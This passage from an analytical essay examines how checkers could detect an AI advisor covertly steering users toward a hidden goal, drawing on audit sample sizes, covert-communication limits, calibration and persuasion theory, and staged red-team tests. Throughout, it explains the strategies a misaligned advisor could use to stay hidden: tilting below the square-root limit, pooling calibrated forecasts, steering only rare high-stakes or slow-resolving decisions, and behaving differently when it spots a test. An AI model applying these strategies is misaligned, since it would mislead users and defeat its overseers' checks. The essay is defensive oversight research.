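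The same formula gives the number of letters needed to detect an advisor that sends 400 of a thousand engineers to firm C when an honest one would send 333. With an honest rate of one third, the variance term p(1 − p) is 0.222 instead of 0.25, and the tilt is 6.7 percentage points. A checker who knows that the honest rate is one third needs about 310 letters.

Many published tests are far too small to find a modest tilt. In *Structured but Fragile* (2026), four models judged plans for defending computer networks, and the researchers switched the labels that said which model had written each plan. They found no average change in score when a plan carried the judge's own name, and concluded that self-preference may not exist among these judges. Each judge had 27 pairs. If each pair were a choice between two options, 27 pairs would be enough to find a tilt of about 24 points, and all four judges'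 108 pairs would be enough to find one of about 12. Scores contain more information than choices, so the real test was probably somewhat more sensitive, but its result is still weak evidence against a tilt of five points.

### The cost of not knowing the goal

These numbers apply only if the checker already knows what the advisor might prefer. If she doesn't, she has to test many candidate preferences, and testing 1,000 of them on an honest advisor at the 5% level would produce about 50 false alarms. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of candidates, so each one has to pass a threshold of 0.005%. For a five-point tilt, this raises the number of decisions she needs from 620 to about 2,240.

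| Size of tilt | One known goal | 1,000 candidates | 1,000,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 155 | 560 | 950 |
| 5 points | 620 | 2,240 | 3,800 |
| 1 point | 15,500 | 56,000 | 95,000 |

The increase is small because the number of decisions needed per candidate grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. The checker can collect a single set of records if the same set works for every candidate. But if each candidate needs its own swapped cases, testing a thousand candidates at 2,240 decisions each takes more than two million decisions.

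CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a search of the second kind. The American security company asked DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open model, to write code, and varied only the description of who or what the code was for. It ran 50 coding tasks with 121 descriptions, five times each, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. The code had vulnerabilities 19% of the time when the prompt gave no description, and severe vulnerabilities 27.2% of the time when the prompt said it was for an industrial control system based in Tibet.

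Each description had 250 responses, so 27.2% is 68 pieces of code. Compared with a baseline of the same size, the difference is about 2.2 standard errors, but with 121 descriptions searched, it would have to be about 3.3 to be significant. On its own, the Tibet result could be luck. The case is stronger because CrowdStrike found significant effects for several related descriptions, such as those mentioning Uyghurs or Falun Gong, which were obvious topics to test. CrowdStrike itself says these biases were fairly easy to anticipate. It also thinks DeepSeek probably didn't train the model to write insecure code on purpose, and suggests that the flaws are a side effect of political training. A paired test can therefore establish a tilt without showing that there is a goal behind it.

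The bigger difficulty is that the list has to contain the advisor's goal. Companies, parties and countries are easy to list. An advisor's goal might instead be for engineers who could later join a regulator to live far from the capital, and nobody would think to test for that. A much smarter advisor may even have preferences about things its checkers have no words for.

### The square-root limit

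A tilt that affects a fixed share of decisions will always show up eventually, so an advisor that wants to remain hidden has to steer a smaller share as the records grow. Suppose an honest advisor would favor one option in 50% of cases. Over 10,000 decisions, the number favoring that option would vary by chance by about 50 in either direction. An advisor that steered 50 extra decisions toward it would produce a count of around 5,050, which honest advisors often produce too. Over a million decisions, chance variation is about 500, so the advisor could hide ten times as many steered decisions, although their share would fall from one in 200 to one in 2,000.

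The 5% test would catch a tilt of this size about 26% of the time. If the probability that the advisor is steering starts at 10%, a pass lowers it only to about 8%.

Engineers who study covert communication, or hiding a signal in background noise, call the same pattern the square-root law. According to *Total Variation Distance Based Performance Analysis of Covert Communication over AWGN Channels* (2020), a transmitter can send on the order of √*n* bits in *n* uses of a channel while a listener does barely better than guessing whether a signal is there. *Covert Optical Communication* (2014) finds that, with optical signals, a transmitter that tries to send more than this either is almost certainly caught or fails to get its message through.

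Neither result depends on how clever the transmitter is. Likewise, if the checker knows the honest rate and which option to count, a much smarter advisor can't steer more decisions unnoticed than a stupid one can. Very little other evidence about detection applies this directly to smarter systems.

The listener's ignorance helps the transmitter. *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* (2026) cites a result in which the transmitter secretly picks one of *T* time slots, and the hidden amount can then grow to the order of √(*n* log *T*). This is the same slow logarithmic growth as in a search through candidate goals. Ignorance of the noise can matter much more. *Covert Communication Over Additive-Noise Channels* (Bouette, Luzzi and Wang, 2024) reports that the square-root law may not hold if the listener is uncertain how the noise behaves. A checker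 who doesn't know the honest rate is in the equivalent position.

### When the honest rate is unknown

Suppose checkers know only that an honest advisor would recommend firm C between 48% and 52% of the time. If the true honest rate is 50%, the advisor can recommend C 52% of the time indefinitely without being detected, however much data the checkers collect. Over a million decisions, it would steer 20,000 people to C, compared with about 500 under the square-root limit.

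A tilt is easier to detect when an honest advisor would hardly ever do the thing being counted. *The Invisible Hand* (2025) analysed 571,057 responses to programming tasks in which the user's code already relied on some company's service. The worst of seven models replaced that service with another provider's in 3.9% of cases. A single user could take such a replacement for a slip, but an honest advisor should make almost none. If an honest advisor made them in 1% of cases, the number in 10,000 decisions would have a standard deviation of about 10, compared with 50 if the honest rate were 50%.

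Swapping names gives a known rate for honest advice only if the name shouldn't matter, and names often carry information. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) gave models ten skincare products that differed only in brand name, one real and nine invented. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 valid trials, where an equal share would have been 10%. The paper treats this as bias, and the models clearly weren't comparing specifications. But a careful shopper who recognised only one of the ten names might well do the same, because an established brand is at least some evidence that the product is what it claims to be.

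Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, tried to get around this by writing sentences whose wording determines the correct label. If a country's funding claims collapse when its partners ask for verification, the right label is "not credible", whether the country is Sweden or Algeria. They collected 1.9 billion data points from 16 open models, and the labels still shifted with the name. The models labeled left-wing politicians more favorably than right-wing ones, and Western companies more favorably than those from the Global South. Larger models showed stronger effects. The dataset is too large for chance to explain the differences, but the researchers concede that some may reflect knowledge of the world. The models were also classifying sentences, which is a fairly different task from giving advice.

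Choi, Choi and Jang (2026), in *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*, distinguish between two possible standards of honesty, treating everyone equally and describing them as they really are. For countries, they prefer the second. They had models vote on 66 failed UN Security Council resolutions on behalf of each permanent member, and compared the answers with the real votes, which make clear what an honest answer would be. In another test, a model has to imagine that one permanent member vetoed a resolution that in fact passed, and guess which one. They count it as bias if the guesses concentrate on one country. But if that country casts more vetoes than the others in real life, an honest model would name it often because it is the best guess.

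A tilt is easier to detect when the checker can construct the cases. Before the 2025 election, the Dutch Data Protection Authority gave four chatbots 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament. An honest advisor should recommend the parties about equally often, allowing for some overlap in their views. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2025) report in *Fact check* that two parties received 56% of the recommendations. With at least eleven parties in the test, an equal split would have given those two no more than 18%. For one chatbot the figure was over 80%, according to the University of Amsterdam (2025), and some parties hardly ever came up even when the profile matched their positions perfectly. The authority's project manager attributed this to chatbots choosing whichever party seems a safe choice on each side. So the tilt is probably an error rather than steering, even though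 it is very large and the rate expected from an honest advisor is fairly well known.

For most advice, nobody can write a test question whose honest answer is known in advance. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026) found that models favor American hotel chains, electric cars and running shoes, whoever the user is. The honest share of American recommendations could be the American share of sales, of the best products, or of what shops near the user stock, and these shares differ. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026) suggests that future audits compare recommendations with an independent list of products matched for price and specification. That would work well for running shoes but less well for jobs or medical treatments, where people would have to draw up the list and a much smarter advisor may have good reasons to disagree with it.

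### A few decisions that matter most

Counting gives every decision equal weight, but ten decisions out of 10,000 might carry half of the total stakes. An advisor could steer those ten, advise honestly on the other 9,990, and shift the count by only about five, while chance alone typically shifts it by 50.

Weighting each decision by its stakes focuses the test on the right cases, but it also shrinks the effective sample. If *w* is the weight of a decision, the weighted test is about as precise as an unweighted one with (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*² decisions. In this example, 10,000 weighted decisions give about the same precision as 40 unweighted ones.

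With so few decisions, the checker can detect only blatant steering. If all ten big decisions go the way the advisor prefers, the checker should be alarmed, because an honest advisor with even odds on each decision would produce this result once in 1,024 times. If seven do, the evidence is much weaker, because the same honest advisor would reach seven or more 17% of the time. An advisor that would honestly have recommended its preferred option in five of the ten can therefore steer two more without much risk of being caught, and those two account for a tenth of everything at stake.

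### Advice written for one person

Large decisions also tend to be the most personal. An advisor that has worked with the engineer for years knows about her debts, her parents' health and how she felt about her last manager. No other engineer has the same history, so there seems to be nothing to compare her letter with. Existing audits mostly avoid this problem by leaving out personal context. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026), which measures brand preferences, lists its short questions and lack of personal context as a limitation. That context can change the result. In *The Popular Get More Popular*, adding any of three user profiles reduced the models' preference for popular brands, and the reduction was significant for two of them.

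The checker can give the engineer's whole history to a hundred identical copies of the advisor, swap the beneficiary in half of them, and compare the letters, which nobody can do with a human advisor. This compares each case with itself, so it works however unusual the person is. The same method gives much more evidence on the ten big decisions, as long as the copies don't recognise the reruns as a test.

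Rerunning one case many times measures very precisely what the advisor does in that case, but a hundred letters about one engineer don't show how it would advise a hundred different engineers. Lehr and colleagues' 11,520 queries covered only three kinds of decision, so their results are much stronger evidence about those three than about advice in general. Swapping firm names also becomes harder as the history gets more detailed. If the engineer has already visited firm C and written to the advisor about it, the checker can't replace C's name without rewriting half of the file, and each change could be a legitimate reason for a different recommendation.

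Pooling across users solves the problem of having too few people. For each user, the checker flips a coin to decide which of two near-tied options benefits the suspected party. An honest advisor recommends that option half the time, however different the users are, so the checker can add up their cases. But she needs access to many people's private conversations, which in practice only the company that runs the advisor is likely to have, and that company may be the suspected party.

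A pooled count can also hide a tilt that runs in opposite directions for different users. An advisor that wants the best engineers at firm C and the rest at firm A might send each firm exactly as many engineers as an honest advisor would. Opposite tilts partly cancel in Lehr and colleagues' data. When they told GPT-4o that it was ChatGPT, it rated the job candidate who praised GPT 0.18 points above the one who praised Gemini. When they told it that it was Gemini, it rated the other candidate 0.07 points higher. Averaged over both conditions, the gap is only about 0.06 points. To find such a tilt, the checker has to divide the users into the right groups before she counts, so she also has to search through the possible groupings.

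## Checking advice against outcomes and known facts

Slanted advice is hard to detect when nobody knows what an honest advisor would have recommended. Checking outcomes seems to avoid that problem. If the advisor says that the engineer's new team has an 80% chance of lasting two years, a checker can wait two years and see whether it lasted. She doesn't need to know anything about the advisor's motives or be nearly as clever as the advisor.

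A single outcome is weak evidence about a probability, because a team with an 80% chance of lasting still closes one time in five. The checker therefore has to judge forecasts in groups. Even then, an advisor can be right about every group the checker examines and still mislead people about particular cases within those groups.

### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if the events it forecasts at a given probability happen about that often. To test this, the checker takes all the days on which the forecaster said 80% and finds the share on which the event happened. She repeats this for every other probability it used, then averages the gaps between forecast and frequency, giving more weight to the forecasts it made more often. The forecaster passes if the average gap is smaller than a margin she set in advance.

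Jain and Perchet (2026), in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, illustrate the calibration test with rain. Each day has an 80% chance of having the same weather as the day before, so a truthful forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain after a wet day and 20% after a dry one. In their ten-day example, it rains on four of the five days with an 80% forecast and one of the five with a 20% forecast, so the truthful forecaster has no error and passes. An overconfident forecaster, which gives 100% after a wet day and 0% after a dry one, fails because both forecasts are 20 percentage points away from the observed frequency of rain.

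A vague forecaster says 60% on five of the days and 40% on the other five. It rains on three of the 60% days and two of the 40% days, so this forecaster also passes with no error. It may know as much about the weather as the truthful one. To stay calibrated in the long run, it only has to mix days with different chances of rain in the right proportions. If two-thirds of its 60% days have a true chance of 80% and one-third have a true chance of 20%, the average chance is 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.2 = 0.6. Pooling means giving the same forecast to cases the forecaster knows are different.

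Jain and Perchet prove that, in the long run, a calibrated forecaster can depart from truthful forecasts only by pooling, which means mixing portions of the cases at different true probabilities and giving every case in a mixture the mixture's average probability. Pooling moves the forecasts closer together without changing their overall average, so their distribution is a mean-preserving contraction of the distribution of truthful forecasts. A forecaster that knows the true chances can produce any such contraction that uses finitely many different forecasts and still pass a calibration test. The result assumes that the process being forecast has stable long-run frequencies, which may be a poor assumption for labor markets or wars.

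A calibrated advisor can be vaguer than it needs to be, but it can't exaggerate. If no team has a better than 80% chance of lasting, an advisor that keeps saying 95% will fail the calibration test.

### What an advisor gains by pooling

Vagueness can remove all the value of advice. Suppose someone decides each day whether to act on an opportunity. She gains 1 if acting succeeds and loses 1 if it fails, so she acts whenever the advisor's forecast of the chance of success is 0.5 or above. The true chance is 0.8 on half of the days and 0.2 on the other half.

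With truthful forecasts, she acts only on the good days and earns an average of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on each of them, or 0.3 a day across all days. Now suppose the advisor wants her to act as often as possible, perhaps because its developer earns a fee each time, so it forecasts 0.5 every day. At 0.5 she expects to break even, and we assume she then does what the advisor wants, so she acts every day. She gains an average of 0.6 on the good days and loses 0.6 on the bad ones, which leaves her with nothing on average. Her opportunities succeed on half of the days, which matches the advisor's forecast.

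The tie isn't important. If the advisor admits that one in every fifty bad days is bad and gives the same forecast on all other days, that forecast rises to about 0.503, and she has a positive reason to act.

A more demanding user gives the advisor less room to steer her but ends up no better off. Suppose she gains 2 from a success and loses 3 from a failure, so she acts only when the forecast is 60% or higher. The advisor can no longer pool all the days under one forecast, because the average chance of success is only 50%. But it can forecast 60% on all of the good days and half of the bad ones, and 20% on the rest. She then acts on 75% of days instead of the 50% she would choose with truthful forecasts, and her average gain falls from 0.5 a day to zero. In both cases the advisor adds bad days to the pool until she is only just willing to act, so the pooled days all look like close calls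 to her, even though each was clearly good or clearly bad.

Economists call this problem Bayesian persuasion, after a model that Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow published in 2011. In the model, a sender learns something about the world and a receiver makes a decision. Before learning anything, the sender commits to a rule for what it will say in each situation. The receiver knows the rule, hears the message, works out what it implies about the world, and does what is best for himself. The Bayesian persuasion payoff is the most the sender can get from any such rule. The commitment matters because a sender that could secretly break its rule would report good news whatever it learned, and the receiver would stop listening.

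An AI advisor makes no such commitment, and its user doesn't know its rule. Jain and Perchet show that a calibration test can take the place of the commitment. If the penalty for failing the test is large enough, an informed forecaster's best long-run payoff equals the Bayesian persuasion payoff. A test meant to keep the advisor honest therefore also makes its vague forecasts credible. This doesn't seem to me a reason to give up the test, since without it the advisor could simply lie. But although a good record is a reason to believe the forecasts, they may still leave out some of what the advisor knows.

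Jain and Perchet describe a financial platform that forecasts each day whether a market will be in a good state for investing. The true chance is always either 5% or 95%. The platform gains reputation from precise forecasts, but it also gains from the time users spend on the site, and they stay longer when they are unsure. For some weights on these two aims, its best calibrated strategy is to say 15% and 85%. To keep those numbers accurate, it says 85% on one in nine of the days when it knows the chance is 5%. A user who invests on those days does so when the platform knows the market will probably be bad, yet the forecasts of 85% still come true 85% of the time. If investing gains or loses 1, her average gain falls from 0.45 a day with precise forecasts to 0.35.

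### A guarantee and where it fails

A user who acts on calibrated forecasts can't end up worse off in the long run than if she had ignored the advisor and done the same thing every day. Jain and Perchet show that she has no regret in the long run, meaning that no single fixed action would have served her better across the days with any given forecast. Pooling can therefore reduce the value of the advice to zero but not below it. Like the square-root limit on hidden tilts, this holds however clever the advisor is.

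The guarantee depends on every day mattering equally. Suppose two days in a hundred, one good and one bad, carry stakes 100 times larger than the others. The advisor says 78.8% on the 49 ordinary good days and the high-stakes bad day, and 21.2% on the 49 ordinary bad days and the high-stakes good day. Both numbers match the long-run frequencies exactly, since (49 × 0.8 + 0.2)/50 = 0.788.

| Per 100 days | Truthful forecasts | Calibrated but steered | No advisor |
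|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary days | +29.4 | +29.4 | 0 |
| Big days | +60 | −60 | 0 |
| Total | +89.4 | −30.6 | 0 |

In this example, a perfectly calibrated advisor leaves the user much worse off than having no advisor. A checker who tested the high-stakes days separately would find the forecasts reversed. But she would have only two such days in every hundred to test, and she would need to know in advance which days the advisor had reason to treat differently.

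### Scoring how informative the forecasts are

The obvious reply is to reward forecasts for being informative as well as calibrated. The Brier score does this by averaging the squared gap between the forecast and what happened, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower is better. In the case with true chances of 0.8 and 0.2, the two strategies score

truthful: 0.8 × (1 − 0.8)² + 0.2 × (0 − 0.8)² = 0.16

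pooled: (1 − 0.5)² = (0 − 0.5)² = 0.25

The gap between scores of 0.25 and 0.16 is large enough that a few hundred days would reveal it. But the checker sees only her own advisor's score. An honest advisor that couldn't tell good days from bad would also forecast 0.5 every day, so its record would be identical to the steering advisor's. The checker can't conclude that 0.25 is a bad score unless someone knows that 0.16 was attainable.

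For rain, people do know roughly what is attainable, because many forecasters have tried. For an advisor much smarter than anyone else, the only evidence may be the advisor's own performance. It doesn't have to look ignorant, either. In this case, a calibrated forecaster's Brier score is 0.25 minus the variance of its forecasts. If the best human experts score 0.22, an advisor capable of 0.16 could pool enough to score 0.19. It would then have thrown away a third of the available improvement, at moments of its own choosing, and would still be the best forecaster anyone had seen. (A rival advisor of similar ability would help here, which is a matter for checking by other AI systems.)

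The Brier score also weights every day equally. In the example with two big days, the steered forecasts score about 0.167 and the truthful ones 0.160, even though the steered forecasts turn a large gain into a loss.

A better approach is to test calibration within finer groups. *Predictions as statements and decisions* notes that always forecasting one half can be well calibrated but rather poor, and adds a requirement called resolution. Roughly, forecasts have good resolution if they are right on average among all the cases that share the same observable background. In the rain example, a checker can easily catch the vague forecaster this way. Anyone can see whether it rained the day before, so the checker groups the days by that and finds that it rains on 80% of the days after a wet one, whatever the forecaster said.

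This works for any distinction the checker can make herself, but not for those that only the advisor can make, which are the reason for consulting it. If the advisor can tell from a company's accounts which teams will close and the checker can't, she can't sort the teams into the groups that would expose the pooling. As the gap in ability grows, more of what the advisor knows depends on distinctions she can't make.

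*Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (2025) sets a requirement, decision calibration, that is tied more closely to how people use forecasts. For each user and each action, the forecasts must be right on average across the cases that lead her to choose that action. For example, a forecast of 0.5 every day meets the requirement if the person acting on it succeeds half the time. Users who follow such forecasts have little to gain from consistently replacing one action with another. But the sender can still pursue its own interests, and the paper's main result is an algorithm for finding the forecasts that serve the sender best while meeting the requirement.

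Users could also stop testing forecasts and instead repeat whatever has worked so far. Jain and Perchet find that, against many such learners, an informed advisor does at least as well as it does under the calibration test, and sometimes better. They leave open which tests, if any, would make truthful forecasting the advisor's best strategy.

### Tests that an ignorant expert can pass

An older line of research found that someone who knows nothing can pass a checker's tests, which sounds even worse for her. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) gives the simplest example. Suppose a test only compares the average forecast with the overall frequency of rain. A fraud starts by saying 50%. After that, he says 100% whenever his forecasts so far add up to less than the number of rainy days, and 0% whenever they add up to more. The two totals never differ by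 more than half a day, so after 100 days his average forecast is within half a percentage point of the actual frequency of rain, whatever the weather did.

The calibration test is harder to cheat on, because it checks every forecast value separately. A fraud who follows a fixed rule can't be sure of passing. If it rains exactly when he puts the chance below 50%, all of his forecasts are badly wrong. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008) credits Oakes with proving that no fixed rule is calibrated on every sequence. In 1998, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that a fraud who chooses his forecasts partly at random can be calibrated in the long run on every possible sequence of outcomes, with no knowledge of the weather. Later work showed that he needs very little randomness, just enough to round his forecasts up or down unpredictably.

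Researchers then looked for a better test and mostly proved that there isn't one. *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) reports that Sandroni showed in 2003 that the problem affects any test that uses only forecasts and outcomes. If a true expert is likely to pass, so is an ignorant expert who plans his forecasts well. The argument treats the test as a game in which nature chooses the probabilities, the expert chooses forecasts, and the expert wins if he passes. If he knew nature's choice, he could report it and would usually win, because the test rarely rejects the truth. The minimax theorem, a basic result of game theory, implies that in a game like this he can do almost as well when he has to choose first, as long as he can randomise. So some random way of forecasting must pass about as often, whatever probabilities nature chooses.

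Olszewski and Sandroni extended this in 2008 to every future-independent test, meaning one that rejects an expert only on the basis of data already in and forecasts already due. The result holds however long the tester waits. Shmaya (2008), in *Many inspections are manipulable*, removed the assumption that a rejection has to come at some finite time. The only exceptions he found among tests of day-by-day forecasts depend on the axiom of choice for their existence, and nobody could run one. Knowing something about the process doesn't help much either. Sandroni and Shmaya show that with finite data the result holds even if everyone knows that the order of the outcomes carries no information.

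*A Nonmanipulable Test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) describes a kind of test that avoids this problem. The expert must hand over an entire theory before any data arrive, stating the chance of rain tomorrow and the chance on every later day after every possible history up to that day. For 30 days this comes to about a billion forecasts, nearly all of them for histories that will never happen. Roughly, the tester fixes a list of possible histories and a neighborhood around each, so small that the theory gives all the neighborhoods together almost no probability. She rejects the theory if the real data fall inside any of them. This rarely happens to a true theory, because its probabilities are correct. But if a fraud picks theories at random, then however he picks them, there are sequences of outcomes on which practically all of his theories fail.

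No human forecaster could write out a billion forecasts. An AI advisor comes closer, because a checker with a fixed copy of it can invent any history and ask the copy for its next forecast. However, Olszewski and Sandroni do not claim that an ignorant expert is likely to fail their test, or that a theory that passes is close to the truth, and they do not confidently recommend using the test.

Whitmeyer and Zhang (2026), in *Testing Experts Who Can Learn*, get a more practical result by changing what counts as expertise. Their expert may start with no better idea of the answer than anyone else, but he knows how to find out more. The tester offers him a payment, asks him to name the outcome he thinks least likely, and charges a penalty if it happens. For example, suppose there are two possible outcomes and two theories, each of which gives a different outcome a 75% chance, and a pilot study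 identifies the right theory 75% of the time. An expert who runs the study pays the penalty with probability 3/8, while a charlatan with no idea which theory is right pays it half the time. With a payment of 45, a penalty of 100 and a study that costs 5, the expert expects to gain 2.5 and the charlatan expects to lose 5, so the charlatan declines. A more confident charlatan might accept, and Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract that every expert accepts can deter every charlatan.

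All of this research is about faked knowledge, whereas an advisor with a hidden goal has real knowledge and misuses it. Even a perfect test for charlatans would pass such an advisor. It could accept Whitmeyer and Zhang's contract, run the pilot study, collect the payment, and then steer people on other questions. Nor do the impossibility results prove that covert steering is undetectable, since they show that passing a test is weak evidence of knowledge. The evidence that passing also reveals little about candour comes from the pooling result. Jain and Perchet connect these results by comparing an informed forecaster with an uninformed one. Both can stay calibrated, but the informed forecaster can gain more by choosing its forecasts strategically. A smarter advisor therefore has more to gain from pooling, and its calibration record needn't be any worse.

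### A false report that fits every known fact

Before any outcomes are available, a checker can compare the advisor's claims with what people already know. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) analyses how far this protects the checker. In its main example, a hospital knows that a risky treatment works for 40% of patients and fails for 60%. Treating a patient gains 1 if the treatment works and loses 1 if it fails, while leaving a patient untreated gains nothing. Without further information the hospital treats nobody, because treating everybody would gain an average of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 per patient.

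The hospital then gives an AI a new piece of information about each patient, say a marker in the blood that 40% of patients have. It doesn't know how the marker relates to the treatment. It asks the AI for the success rate in each group, and treats a group if the reported rate is at least one half. Suppose that the marker in fact identifies exactly the patients who need treatment. For a thousand patients, the possible reports look like this:

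| Group | Patients | Truly need treatment | Honest report | False report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker | 400 | 400 | 100% | 0% |
| No marker | 600 | 0 | 0% | 67% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 400 | 40% | 40% |

The hospital can check the bottom row, which is correct in both reports. With the honest report, it treats the 400 patients who need treatment and scores 0.4 per patient. With the false one, it treats the other 600, none of whom benefit, and scores −0.6. The false report leads to the worst possible outcome without contradicting anything known beforehand.

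Fudenberg and Liang assume that a misaligned AI's goals are the exact opposite of the hospital's, which is much more hostile than most steering would be. But an advisor that only wanted to sell more treatments would tell the same lie, harming patients as a side effect, because the false report leads to 600 treatments and the honest one to 400. It couldn't get all thousand patients treated, since that would require both groups to reach 50% when the average is 40%.

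The problem shrinks quickly as people know more. Suppose the hospital also knows that the treatment works for 10% of younger patients and 70% of older ones, and that the two groups are equally large. The average is still 40%, but the AI's report now has to match what the hospital knows about each age group. By Fudenberg and Liang's formulas, the worst case under full reliance rises from −0.6 to 0, and the best case is still 0.4. The hospital can get 0.2 without any AI by treating only the older patients. Each fact that people establish for themselves leaves the advisor less room to lie, and how much room it has depends on what its users know, not on how clever it is. But people will want a much smarter advisor most for questions on which they have few facts of their own.

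### Limiting how many cases the advisor can influence

Fudenberg and Liang propose limiting the share of patients whose treatment the AI can affect. The hospital doesn't have to know whether the AI is honest. Instead, the hospital chooses information that separates only a small group from the rest, such as a marker that 19% of patients have.

If the AI claims that nobody with this marker needs treatment, the success rate among the other 81% can be at most 0.40/0.81, or 49.4%. That is below one half, so the hospital won't treat them whatever the AI reports. The AI can only decide whether the 19% with the marker receive treatment. The hospital gains 0.19 if the AI is honest and the marker is informative, because all the patients treated need it, and loses 0.19 if the AI is hostile, because none of them do.

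A small relaxation of the limit more than doubles the possible damage. With a marker that 21% of patients have, the same lie implies a 50.6% success rate among the other 79%, so the hospital treats them. In the worst case, 60 of every 100 patients then get a treatment that fails and only 19 get one that works, for a payoff of −0.41.

| How much the hospital relies on the AI | Best case | Worst case |
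|---|---|---|
| Fully | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| Just under 20% of patients | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Not at all | 0 | 0 |

If the AI is honest, the limit halves the benefit, because 200 of the 400 patients in every thousand who need treatment don't get it. Whether the limit is still worthwhile depends on the probability α that the AI is misaligned. Suppose the hospital cares only about the average of the best and worst cases, weighted by their probabilities. Then full reliance is worth 0.4 − α, the limit is worth 0.2 − 0.4α, and no reliance is worth nothing. The hospital should rely on the AI fully if α is below one third, use the limit if α is between one third and one half, and not use the AI at all if α is higher.

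At the 10% probability of steering used earlier, full reliance is worth 0.3 and the limit only 0.16. This result depends on counting an expected loss of one patient the same whether it comes from scattered mistakes or from one system that misleads every hospital at once. People who consider the second kind of loss worse should set limits at a lower α, and they may want to limit the stakes the advisor can influence as well as the number of cases.

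In the basic model, a partial limit has no advantage in expected value when the treatment works for fewer than a third of patients or more than two thirds. The hospital should then trust the AI fully if α is below one half and otherwise not at all. A limit still makes sense if the hospital won't accept harm above a fixed level. For example, if 30% of patients need treatment and the hospital will accept mistreating at most 10%, it should use information that singles out at most 10% of patients.

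Fudenberg and Liang also consider a hospital that can limit how much the new information could reveal. Partial reliance can then be strictly best even when few patients need treatment. The hospital picks information that can prove a patient needs treatment but never that one doesn't. With a 30% success rate and α at one half, it would choose information that can single out about 16% of patients as certain to benefit, while leaving everyone else with at least a 16% chance. The best case is about 0.16 and the worst about −0.11, so the most good the advisor can do exceeds the most harm.

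Unlike every test, these limits work without detecting anything, but they require a lot of control. The hospital has to know the overall success rate, decide exactly what the AI sees, and make sure it can't work out the rest. That may be possible for a system that reads one marker in a blood sample. But the engineer's advisor reads her whole history, and nobody could say which details separate her from 19% of other engineers. A much smarter advisor would also be better at inferring facts that its users had tried to withhold.

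### Outcomes that arrive late or cannot be scored

Fudenberg and Liang study a single decision with no feedback. If the hospital saw results as it treated patients, it would soon discover that the report about the 40% marker was false. The AI said that the treatment works for two thirds of the patients without the marker. If that were true, the chance of it failing in all of the first ten would be (1/3)¹⁰, or about one in 59,000. A small pilot would expose the lie, and an advisor that expected a pilot would have to fall back on pooling, which can do much less harm when the stakes are equal. Much of the protection that checkers get from outcomes depends on how soon they see the results.

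If an advisor recommends a treatment to prevent strokes over ten years, even the first ten results will arrive too late to help check its advice. Assigning engineers to teams involves a similar delay. If the advisor places a thousand engineers a month and a checker scores each placement after two years, the advisor will have advised 24,000 people before she scores the first one. By then its developer may have replaced it with a newer model, and her scores will apply to a system that is no longer used.

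An advisor that forecasts honestly on questions that resolve quickly may still steer on slow ones. It can usually tell which of its forecasts somebody will score soon. If it is truthful about those and steers only on the others, it passes as often as an honest advisor would, so a pass is no evidence of honesty. Quick forecasts are a reasonable test for ordinary errors, since a forecaster who is careless about next month is probably careless about next year. To test better for steering, the checker can follow a random sample of slow cases to the end, because the advisor can't tell which ones she will pick, but she still has to wait for the results.

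Some outcomes are never observed. The engineer finds out how firm C turned out, but not how she would have done at A. Jain and Perchet mention a related case, in which the user sees only the payoff from the action she took. Standard methods can estimate the payoffs of the other actions, but only if she sometimes tries them. A checker could assign jobs at random to 20 of a thousand engineers and give each of them a weight of fifty to represent the whole group. Few people would accept a random choice between a good job and a bad one. They might accept one between nearly tied offers, where they would lose almost nothing, but the true difference there is a point or two out of 81, which no one could detect in 20 careers.

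Advice can also change the outcome later used to judge it. If the advisor tells a thousand engineers that A's team will probably close, and they all go elsewhere, the team may close because nobody joined it, and the forecast counts as a success. Jain and Perchet's model excludes this by assuming that the user's actions don't affect what happens next, and they list the case where those actions do as an open problem. An advisor has little influence of this kind if only a few people consult it, but if it advised most of a profession, it could make many of its own forecasts come true, and its record would improve as its influence grew.

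## Staged tests and audits of the advisor's behaviour

A checker can invent a case instead of waiting years for a real outcome. She can make up an engineer, decide which job suits the engineer best, and read the advisor's letter a minute later. This kind of deliberate attack on a system is called red-teaming. To red-team for steering, the checker builds cases in which the user's interest and the advisor's suspected goal call for different advice, and sees which one the advice follows.

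Suppose she suspects that the advisor wants engineers at firm C. She can learn little from one letter about three near-tied offers, because C is a sensible answer. So she makes C worse, lengthening the commute and cutting the pension until it is worth about 75 to the invented engineer, then 70, then 60, while A stays at 81. At 60, any competent honest advisor recommends A. If this one still recommends C, she removes whatever she thinks makes C attractive to the advisor and changes nothing else. A switch to A would be good evidence that something other than the engineer's interest produced the recommendation of C. The lowest value at which the advisor still recommends C also shows roughly how much of the user's interest it will give up.

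She can also write the evidence herself. If she plants a warning in C's accounts that an expert would catch but the engineer would miss, an honest advisor should mention it.

These cases only catch an advisor that steers more than it needs to. An advisor that steers only between nearly tied offers will give the right answer whenever the checker can be sure what it is. The checker can also plant only warnings that she would recognise herself. A bigger worry is that the advisor may treat an invented engineer differently from a real one.

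### What tests are worth if the advisor can't recognise them

Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, model this worry as a game. A developer has an AI but doesn't know whether it is aligned or misaligned. The AI can take a good action or a bad one. The developer gains *G* from the good action and loses 1 from the bad one, and the aligned AI shares those payoffs. The misaligned AI gains *R* from the bad action and loses 1 from the good one. If the developer never deploys the AI, everyone gets zero. The developer can't punish the AI or restrict its options, and can only run tests before deciding whether to deploy it.

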